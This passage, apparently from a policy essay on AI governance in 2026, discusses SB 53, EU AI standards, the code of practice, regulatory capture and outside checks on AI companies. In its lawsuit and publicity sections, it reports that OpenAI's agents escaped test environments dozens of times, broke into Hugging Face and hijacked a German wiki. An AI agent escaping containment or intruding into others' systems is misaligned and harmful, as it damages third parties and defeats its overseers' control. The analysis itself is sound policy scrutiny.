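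In the best-known American case, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July attack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, during a test of their hacking skills. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A court may have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, which SB 53 largely leaves the company to decide.

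It isn't clear that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack. The law requires companies to report critical safety incidents, which normally involve death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A serious break-in during a hacking test could fall outside all these categories.

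Governments changed some AI releases in 2026, but they used powers other than AI laws. The US executive branch used export controls to restrict Fable 5, and it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. Anthropic and OpenAI each decided for themselves to delay training.

### Does disclosure take power from companies?

Supporters can argue that the state laws made companies' safety promises binding. Before 2026, an American company that ignored its safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. California can now fine it, and an auditor in Illinois will soon check whether a company followed its framework. The ban on misleading statements should also make companies more careful when they describe their risks. For example, SB 53 now covers the kind of claim that METR questioned when it found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed a threshold.

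Disclosure also weakens the secrecy that protected Beck's car maker. The regular summaries of internal risks can reach state officials before a company releases a model, when it can still change course fairly easily. Legislators who know more can write better laws, and New York's regulator can recommend changes to the Act in its annual report. Germany's rules on genetic engineering started as guidelines that bound only some researchers, so weak early rules don't rule out stronger control later.

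However, the legislatures admit they were following the companies. California's lawmakers declared in SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing safety frameworks, and New York's used almost the same words. For those developers, the laws require what they were already doing and let them keep deciding what the frameworks contain. The laws may even strengthen the companies' position. Beck thought industry got its legitimacy from elected governments, and a company that follows its own rules can now say it is obeying the law.

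Voters and most legislators also see only part of this information. Companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, although they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. Summaries of internal risks go to officials in confidence, so the executive receives much of the new information.

The case that AI laws have transferred power from companies is strongest for incident reports and audits, where a company can no longer choose to stay silent. It is weakest for danger thresholds, which determine when a model needs more protection. Under California's SB 53, a company that raises a threshold because a competitor is catching up must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, but the law gives no official the power to reject those reasons.

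## Who writes the detail that AI laws leave open?

A law can require a company to test its product properly without defining a proper test. Somebody has to define it before the company can comply or an inspector can object. In the American states, the company mostly does this itself, in its own safety framework. The European Union gave the job to private standards bodies for high-risk AI systems and to a group of outside experts for general-purpose models, and companies took part in both processes.

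### From Article 17 to a standard

Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a quality management system. This is a set of written policies and procedures for keeping the product within the law. It must cover 13 things, including testing, data management and who is accountable for what, but the article doesn't specify how thorough the testing has to be.

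Since 1985, the EU legislature has set "essential requirements" in product law, and the Commission has asked recognised standards bodies to write harmonised standards that fill in the technical detail. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, about a year before the legislature finished the AI Act, and replaced it in 2025.

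CEN and CENELEC had set up a committee on AI, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in 2021, and one of its working groups drafted the standard on quality management. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the European Commission ruled it out for Article 17 because it used a different idea of risk. The Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights, while the international standard mainly covers risks to an organisation's own objectives.

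A draft European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which outsiders can comment through their national standards body, and then a formal vote of the members. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC said in its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* that AI standards could skip the vote if the enquiry went well. The committee would then deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. CEN-CENELEC called this "an exceptional and temporary measure". It adopted the quality management standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*.

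An adopted standard gains legal effect only after the Commission checks that it reflects the Act and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows the standard then has what the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* calls a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that the maker has met the duty unless they can show otherwise. A company may ignore the standard and prove its compliance in another way, but few will want the extra cost and doubt.

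The committee's power depends on how precise its standards are. Article 15 of the Act, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If a standard set a maximum error rate, the committee would decide what share of job applicants a program may wrongly reject. If the standard only required companies to choose a rate and record their reasons, each company would decide for itself, with a legal presumption that it complied with the Act.

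### Who sits on the committee?

Outsiders cannot easily find out who writes these standards. JTC 21's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's names or affiliations without consent when they pass on unofficial information from a meeting. According to an entry on the AI Standards Hub, following the drafting used to require insider access or piecing together fragments of minutes.

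Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business influence in Brussels, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group said a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission replied that it held no official figures, but cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

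Both statements may be true. "Independents" could include consultants to technology companies, which is why the campaigners wanted consultants to disclose their clients. A headcount also doesn't show who has time to write drafts and attend every meeting.

The EU pays for some of the time that goes into work on standards. The table shows the average yearly grants to four organisations that represent interests other than big business. The grants are for all their work on standards, of which AI is only a part.

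| Organisation | Represents | Average yearly EU grant |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation | Workers | €366,000 |

Together they receive about €4.2 million a year. The Commission concedes that long procedures and a lack of specialised skills still make it hard for them to take part. ECOS mostly follows the AI work, but Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafted the quality management standard, and the consumer group has experts in every working group. Large companies therefore don't control all the important positions.

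The Commission also argues that standards need industry's expertise. It says that applying the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups would bar companies that make AI systems from taking part. That is a good reason not to exclude them, but it doesn't explain why the public shouldn't know who employs each expert.

Seven Commission officials attend the committee as observers without a vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their structure and level of detail. The Commission can refuse to endorse a finished standard, but says it has no power to interfere in the technical content as long as the standard meets the law. Private experts write the detail and officials accept or reject it, whereas at Kalkar German officials decided what the legal standard required of a reactor.

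### Late standards and later duties

The Commission's first request set a deadline of April 2025. That month the standards bodies said they were behind schedule and would probably finish in 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). The revised request moved the deadline to August 2026, the month when the first high-risk duties would have started. A timeline from the Council of the EU projected delivery in the second half of 2026.

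Smith, who writes about AI standardisation, attributes the delay to a complex task, a tight timetable and too few resources. JTC 21 is also one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and it works by consensus. Including more interests therefore probably slowed the drafting, which is a problem for critics who want the committee both to be more balanced and to meet its deadlines.

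The unfinished standards helped to delay the high-risk duties. The original timetable gave companies about 16 months between the deadline for the standards and the start of the first duties. The new start date of December 2027 is again 16 months after the revised deadline for the standards.

An early version of the proposal would have tied the law even more closely to the committee's progress. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act High-Risk Rules Timeline Fractures* describes a plan to let the Commission adjust the starting date according to when standards and guidance appeared. The final text has fixed dates, so another delay in the committee can't postpone the duties unless the legislature votes again.

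The EU could also have relied less on the committee. Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission, a public body, write "common specifications" itself if the standards are late or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to do so, though it might issue guidance. It preferred to wait for the private committee's standards.

The extra time may not solve much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU "only bought (itself) more time" and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. If she is right, companies would only have had to meet bad requirements sooner had the committee finished on time.

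### Is a standard part of the law?

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because such a standard is part of EU law once the Official Journal refers to it, even though a private organisation wrote it. The judges relied on the Commission's control over how these standards are made, including its "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies. The case came from Ireland, where James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone that later swelled and cracked the floors. The company sued the supplier, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone.

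If a standard is part of the law, people should be able to read it, but standards bodies charge for copies. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the standards bodies' copyright. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission and found an overriding public interest in access to standards that have legal effects.

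Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the drafting must also be open. The Commission reads the ruling more narrowly. It says that the public has no special right to see a draft or the meeting minutes, because a draft has no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' business.

The Commission's reading is probably closer to what the court decided, since the ruling depended on the standards' legal effects. But under that reading, people gain a right to see the full text only when they can no longer change it. The public enquiry partly makes up for this, although under the fast procedure comments may not be considered until the next version. Outsiders face a milder form of the problem Beck described at the car maker, where outsiders learned of a plan after the company had committed to it.

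Elected politicians also get involved late. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after a reference to it appears in the Official Journal, but the Commission decides whether to withdraw the reference.

On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She can't force it to comply. The general rules on standardisation may change too, because the Commission has proposed a new regulation. Adach welcomed the proposal for the think tank OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026).

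### The code of practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, before standards would be ready, so the Act provided for a code of practice in the meantime. The Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write it, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations could comment on three drafts, which appeared between November 2024 and March 2025. Companies that develop the models also had separate workshops with the drafters. The final text came out on 10 July 2025.

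Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while the others have to convince the Commission in some other way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code went far beyond the Act.

Critics thought the code had become too weak. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) write in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that it "was diluted at each stage until protections for human rights were made optional". They take this judgment from a 2025 commentary and don't compare the drafts themselves. The judgment fits the third draft, which moved large-scale discrimination from the risks companies had to assess to a list of risks they could consider. In the final version, every signatory to the safety chapter must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction,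 loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people.

Signatories must also consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, so "optional" is slightly too strong for the final text. But a company has much more freedom to conclude that its model poses no serious risk of discrimination than to leave out cyberattacks.

Even the code needs further detail. Article 55 of the Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, and Commitment 8 of the code requires them to say who is responsible for doing so. They must assign four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and checking that the arrangements work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets that commitment much as a court would interpret a statute, and adds a checklist for companies. The checklist is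 therefore three steps away from the text the European Parliament voted on.

Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that, under the code's own terms, readers should interpret it by its purpose because AI is developing so quickly. This makes it harder for a company to exploit a loophole in the wording, but it also gives more discretion to whoever interprets the purpose, usually the company first and the AI Office later.

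The drafting of the code was easier to follow than that of the standards, because the Commission published the drafts and named the people responsible for them. The code also has legal consequences, unlike the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Call on 9 November 2026 with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Since nobody wrote the detail, each company can decide when outside testing is appropriate.

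### Do companies write the laws too?

If companies also shape the statutes, limiting their influence over standards won't return the decision to the public. Researchers call it "regulatory capture" when an industry turns regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence caused it. By this definition, persuading legislators to pass a good law isn't capture.

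In January and February 2024, researchers held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, most of them in the United States. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most didn't think such companies had already captured American policy. They worried more about weak laws, or none, than about strict laws that keep out new competitors.

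| Way of influencing policy | Interviews that named it as important (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Companies' voluntary practices can set the agenda for later regulation, and experts named Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. One expert, a former congressional staffer, thought large companies might want the law to require what they already do, because complying would cost them little and competitors would have to match them. California's SB 53 later followed that pattern. Wei and colleagues add that a voluntary practice can still be a good one, so the pattern doesn't prove capture.

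Only one interviewee suggested that companies might be deliberately delaying the work of standards bodies, which is far too little evidence to explain why JTC 21 was late. The interviews also took place before the EU or any of the three states had adopted its law, so they record informed people's fears rather than the laws' final contents.

Birhane and colleagues tried to measure influence by counting reports of it. Over ten months, seven experts built a list of 27 "mechanisms of capture", from lobbying and bribery to hype and standard-setting by industry groups. The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Experts had collected 25 of the articles, and the researchers had sampled the other 75 from Reuters coverage between October 2023 and March 2025. They found 249 instances. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and violations or doubtful interpretations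 of existing law. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles.

The choice of articles strongly affected the result. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles the experts had collected but only 3 per cent of the Reuters sample, perhaps because it seldom makes the news. Two people read each article, and they agreed exactly on only 21 of the 100 and had nothing in common on 35 before settling their differences by discussion. The list of tactics is also very broad. It includes breaches of copyright law, which may harm authors without changing any rule. Birhane and colleagues do not say whether any of these tactics changed a law, so their count is better evidence of how many tactics companies use than of how well those tactics work.

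In *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) suggest why large technology companies might be unusually effective at influencing policy. They start from the American political scientist John Kingdon's theory that a new policy becomes likely when three things come together: a problem people take seriously, a workable solution and favourable politics. An ordinary lobby group might supply one of these, but Khanal and colleagues argue that the largest technology companies influence all three, mainly to serve themselves. In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026) call such companies "super policy entrepreneurs".

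Anthropic fits the pattern, though it is younger and smaller than most of the companies the theory describes. Its risk reports describe the problem, its safety framework supplied a model for a solution, and its money has gone into election campaigns. The theory explains why legislators may struggle to find advice that the companies haven't influenced. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly argues that lawmakers need technical knowledge even to ask sensible questions about AI, and that much of that knowledge is in the industry they want to regulate. The theory doesn't show that the policies resulting from this influence are bad.

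### Lobbying and elections

Companies pay for most of the lobbying on AI. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 per cent of them. That year, 77 per cent of the AI meetings registered by senior members of the European Commission were with industry. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl estimated in 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year lobbying the EU, about a third more than in 2023. These figures measure lobbying effort, and they combine companies that lobby for opposite things.

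The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) describes a complaint in which four civil society organisations allege a conflict of interest in the appointment of the Commission's Special Envoy for Industrial AI.

Before the US midterms of November 2026, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta also put large sums into campaign groups that opposed strict AI laws. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups did poorly and those favouring safety rules did well. It also thought AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so candidates on the losing side may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

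Voters had a real choice between two approaches to AI, but money from the AI industry helped to promote both, so the result was not simply a victory of citizens over companies either. In February 2026 Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

### Asking to be bound

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law and called them an early outline. The table compares the principles with what Anthropic already does and what existing laws require.

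| Proposed principle | What Anthropic already does | What existing AI laws require |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Publishes risk reports | Assessments in the EU, published summaries in the three states |
| Testing and auditing | Lets outside groups test its models | Testing in the EU, yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Embedded evaluators | Has worked with them since autumn 2026 | Nothing |
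| Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement | Waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Nothing |
| Pacing the frontier | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Nothing |

Anthropic had published a more detailed plan in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that under this plan, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. The government would also have the authority to block risky models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Amodei's complaint that "policy—and especially legislation—moves very slowly", which resembles Jänicke's view in 1979.

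These proposals make it hard to dismiss the company's request as insincere, because a firm that wanted only mild rules could have stopped at supporting SB 53. A power to block models would give a public body a decision that American law still leaves to the companies. The assignment system would also fix a weakness in the Illinois law, which lets each company choose its own auditor.

Self-interest could still explain much of the plan. Anthropic already does some version of everything in the table, so a law based on it would probably cost the company less than it would cost competitors, as the former staffer in Wei's study suspected. A limit on speed also protects whoever is ahead when it takes effect. And if a federal law required all companies to slow down together, Anthropic could slow down without losing customers or risking an antitrust case.

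*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), however, argues that large technology firms have more often exploited existing rules than sought new ones to keep competitors out. Companies' use of AI policy against competitors came up in only three of the interviews in Wei's study, and one expert thought regulation would hardly matter as a barrier when a training run already costs a billion dollars.

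A company can ask for a federal law that is stricter overall but would weaken part of what state legislatures have already passed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that a federal law should override state laws only on the specific safety functions it covers, and The Decoder adds that it should do so only if it is at least as strict. Yet the plan gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, as California does, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. If Congress adopted the plan and overrode the states on reporting, companies would have more time in New York and Illinois, though Anthropic might accept the shorter deadline.

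Both readings can be true, because a company may sincerely want a law and also want one that suits it. Whatever Amodei's motives, legislators need to decide who will write the detail, especially for the speed limits. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration varied so much with the method that whoever chose the method could decide whether a company had broken such a limit.

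## Who should decide, and what checks exist outside legislatures?

In the last pages of *Risk Society*, Beck sketched three ways politics might respond to techno-economic subpolitics. He preferred the one that gives parliaments few new powers over technology and relies on courts, journalists and people who criticise their own employers. OpenAI faced all three in 2026, so its case is a good test of how much these checks can achieve while companies still make the main decisions about AI.

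### Beck's three futures

Beck thought politics would most likely carry on as before, because most politicians and scientists, whatever their party, already favoured that. They could point out that people had criticised industry for 200 years without stopping it, and that mass unemployment left governments little room to try. On this view, a new hazard is a technical problem that somebody will eventually solve, probably at a profit. Beck worried mainly about the effect on democracy. He feared that voters who saw governments fail repeatedly would lose faith in democratic rules as well as in politicians and call for a "strong hand". He thought Germany's past might then return in a different form.

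Parliaments could extend their control to technology by debating microelectronics or genetics before anyone makes the basic decisions about their use. In one of several versions of this idea that Beck mentions, "modernization parliaments" would examine and approve companies' plans. Another version copies the welfare state, which insured workers against poverty in old age. It could insure people against illness caused by pollution without making each victim prove which factory was responsible.

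The name "modernization parliament" is misleading, because its members would be unelected experts from different disciplines. Such a body could refuse a plan, a power no official has before an American company trains a frontier model. But unless its members answered to the public in some way, it would mostly move decisions from one group of specialists to another.

Beck favoured what he called "differential politics". He thought that modern societies have no centre that could steer technology, and that laws should therefore help courts, media, professions and citizens check one another. He considered independent courts and media essential but not sufficient, because outsiders often lack the technical knowledge to recognise a danger or a safer alternative. People inside a profession have that knowledge, so Beck wanted the law to protect their right to criticise their profession, much as it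 protects the right to strike. He argued that the public could judge what laboratories were preparing only when "medicine opposes medicine" and nuclear physicists openly disagree with one another. Parliament would still set the legal framework, protect rights and help opponents reach agreement.

### Why he feared parliamentary control

Beck expected parliamentary control to obstruct research and automation with bureaucracy. He also warned of "scientific authoritarianism", in which officials impose whatever their experts consider correct. His more basic objection was that the plan relied on a political centre that steers society, and he thought no such centre existed. He thought that voters who hold one leader responsible for everything that happens in a country are choosing a dictator.

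Britain's experience with IVF suggests he worried too much about bureaucracy. Clinics and embryo researchers have needed a licence from a public authority since August 1991, when the licensing rules in the 1990 Act took effect, and both treatment and research have continued. Requiring a licence for every frontier model might cause longer delays, since companies release models far more often than doctors invent fertility treatments.

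Beck's own proposal also has a gap. He asks how, without regulations or votes in parliament, anyone could control research that redefines life and death, and answers that the law should protect critics. But critics can only expose a danger, and someone still has to decide what to do about it. He admits he can't say in detail which rules his plan would need. He also says the three futures don't exclude one another, so a country could have both a licensing authority and well-protected critics.

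### Brent Spar

Beck later used the Brent Spar protests to illustrate citizen subpolitics. In February 1995 the British government approved Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the deep Atlantic. Greenpeace activists occupied the buoy at the end of April, and television crews filmed Shell's attempts to remove them. Motorists in Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark began boycotting Shell petrol, and Helmut Kohl, the German chancellor, supported them. Shell abandoned the plan on 20 June, the same day the British prime minister defended it in parliament.

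The boycott changed Shell's decision within weeks. Beck gave more credit to television and the motorists than to Greenpeace, and compared the motorists' choice of petrol station to a vote. But the comparison raises a problem, because the motorists overruled Britain's elected government and few of them were British. Greenpeace also had to apologise for greatly overestimating how much oil was left in the buoy. The boycott stopped Shell from sinking one buoy. Other oil companies were not bound until three years later, when governments around the north-east Atlantic agreed to ban the dumping of most such structures.

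### California takes OpenAI to court

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances rather than the state's AI law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models during experiments while assuring the public that it was watching them closely. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped from the test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

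The older laws could achieve more than SB 53, which provides for fines, because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 times OpenAI lost control of its agents as one violation, the penalties would total about $400,000. The court could also count violations another way, such as by the number of customers misled, and reach a far higher total. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls unlawful.

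By early December the suit had not visibly changed what OpenAI did. In August, well before Bonta sued, the company had promised more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found. That is a weak defence if OpenAI broke the law, but it is a fair criticism of regulating by lawsuit, because an order against OpenAI wouldn't bind Anthropic or Google.

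During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Representative Greg Casar got less information when he wrote to Altman in August with questions about the attacks. In his follow-up letter, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he wanted. Unlike Casar, Bonta could issue subpoenas, but he says OpenAI answered them mainly with published material and a few dozen redacted messages, so he may need a judge to get the rest.

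A private lawsuit has had a clearer effect. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided him towards suicide, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Attorney General Bonta was "encouraged" by what OpenAI did after the suit. At least eight states have since sued over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida, which filed the first of these state suits, also accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

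All these cases began after people complained of harm. A court can make a company pay for damage and change its behavior, which may also deter other companies. But a court normally needs a plaintiff with evidence, and someone who fears that the next model will be dangerous has very little evidence before the company has trained it.

Publicity was sometimes faster. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew for months but said nothing until independent researchers revealed the hijacking. OpenAI has since conceded that it needs clearer disclosure standards, and around the end of September it alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents. The criticism probably helped prompt those warnings, though Bonta's investigation had also begun by then.

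### Three researchers lose their jobs

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, so they resembled the inside experts Beck wanted the law to protect.

Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Nolan cites press reports that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation, some of it about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI has good reason to keep such details secret, because its own agents have just broken into its systems.

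The researchers give a different account. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the attack, says the company told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they followed the working norms of the time and that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything. They argue that their former colleagues can't know what is allowed if conduct that was normal a month earlier can now end in dismissal. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

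The two accounts are partly compatible, since the researchers may have broken a written rule that nobody had enforced until then. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI didn't say what the three had shared. The dispute resembles one from 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* gives Aschenbrenner's side and notes that OpenAI had not answered it more than a week later.

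OpenAI defended its decision to dismiss the three researchers, so their protest changed nothing for them. They had addressed their letter to oversight bodies within the company they were criticising, including the board committee that can halt a release. Staff criticism can still be useful outside the company. In the complaint against OpenAI, Bonta quotes a warning by current and former employees that AI companies could soon irreversibly lose control of their models.

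### What whistleblower law protects

The law probably gave the three researchers no protection. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Nolan, says California generally protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or within their own company. Bullock knows of no law that covers disclosures to private safety groups, and he thinks there probably shouldn't be one.

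SB 53 sets the same limit. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report that the company has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate the problem, but not reports to METR. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

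These rules are an improvement because an employee no longer has to show that the company broke a law before warning the state about a catastrophic danger. But they fall well short of what Beck wanted. He complained about regulations that make people "opinion slaves" of their employers, and he wanted engineers to be able to tell the outside world about the risks they create. Under SB 53, the warning goes to officials, and the public may never hear of it.

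Bullock's caution is reasonable, because a general right to share confidential material could give careless people details of a model's security. A legislature could reduce this risk by protecting disclosures to evaluators it has accredited and bound to secrecy. The evaluators could then publish their conclusions without revealing the details, as METR did in its study of Anthropic.

### Staff, customers and neighbours

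In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) argues that AI researchers and engineers can check their employers because their skills are scarce and they can easily find other work. She cites earlier protests as evidence but also notes signs that resistance to military work has weakened. The table lists two of her examples alongside other attempts by staff and citizens to change what a technology company does.

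| Who acted | What they wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google staff, 2018 | An end to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon | Google didn't renew the contract and promised not to build AI weapons, then dropped the promise in 2025 |
| Google and Amazon staff | An end to a cloud contract with Israel | Both companies kept it, and in 2024 Google dismissed about 50 protesters |
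| OpenAI staff, 2023 | Altman's return as chief executive | The board reinstated him |
| ChatGPT users, 2026 | An end to OpenAI's military deal, among other things | OpenAI kept the deal but added a clause against domestic surveillance |
| City council of Tucson, Arizona, 2025 | No large data centre in the city | The developer pursued the project outside the city limits |
| Residents of Caledonia, Wisconsin, 2025 | No Microsoft data centre in their village | Microsoft gave up the site and looked for another one nearby |

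The OpenAI staff who got Altman reinstated had more power than any of the others, because the company could hardly have survived if they had left. But they used that power against a board that was meant to protect the public interest. Employees can have their own interests, such as shares in the company, so their influence doesn't always serve the public.

Staff have also tried to change the rules on speaking out. In June 2024 current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduces. They wanted companies to stop silencing critics and to tolerate public warnings when internal channels failed. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released former staff from agreements not to criticise it, after journalists revealed that it used them. The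 dismissals of 2026 suggest that the larger demand is still unmet.

The *Pacing the Frontier* statement of July 2026 asked the government for help, so its effect is harder to judge from what companies did. According to Korbak and his colleagues, 394 of its signatories worked at OpenAI, and Wang had coined the term "pacing". Amodei used the word in the titles of both his essays on slowing AI down. The staff therefore influenced how executives talk about the subject, but nobody has shown that they caused either company's delay.

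Chatbot customers can switch to a competitor within minutes, which makes a boycott easy to join, as it was for the motorists who boycotted Shell in 1995. After OpenAI signed its deal with the Department of War, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their subscriptions. OpenAI amended the contract within days, and Altman admitted that the original announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Some of OpenAI's own staff had also objected, so the boycott wasn't the only pressure on the company. A boycott would be harder to organise against a training run, which nobody outside the company can see. It would also do little for people who never use the product but could be victims of an attack carried out with it.

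Local votes on data centres are closer to official politics than to subpolitics, since city councils are elected. Unlike national AI laws, these votes can stop a project before it starts. Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security firm, estimated that local opposition blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. But a council decides about land, water and power lines, not about the models a company trains in the building, and the company can usually find another town.

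Staff, customers or residents who got at least part of what they wanted won a changed contract, a different building site or, in Altman's case, the return of a chief executive. None of these efforts made a company change its danger thresholds or abandon a frontier model. Those decisions are harder for outsiders to see, and they matter more to the company than a single contract or site.

### When is private power legitimate?

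In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) offers a test for this kind of power. He focuses on algorithmic intermediaries, his term for computer systems through which people deal with one another, such as search engines, social networks and chatbots. Unlike a telephone line, such a system can monitor what people do and change how it treats them while they use it. Whoever runs it therefore governs part of their lives. Lazar thinks someone can exercise this power properly if the ends are justified, the procedures are legitimate and the people in charge have the authority to use it.

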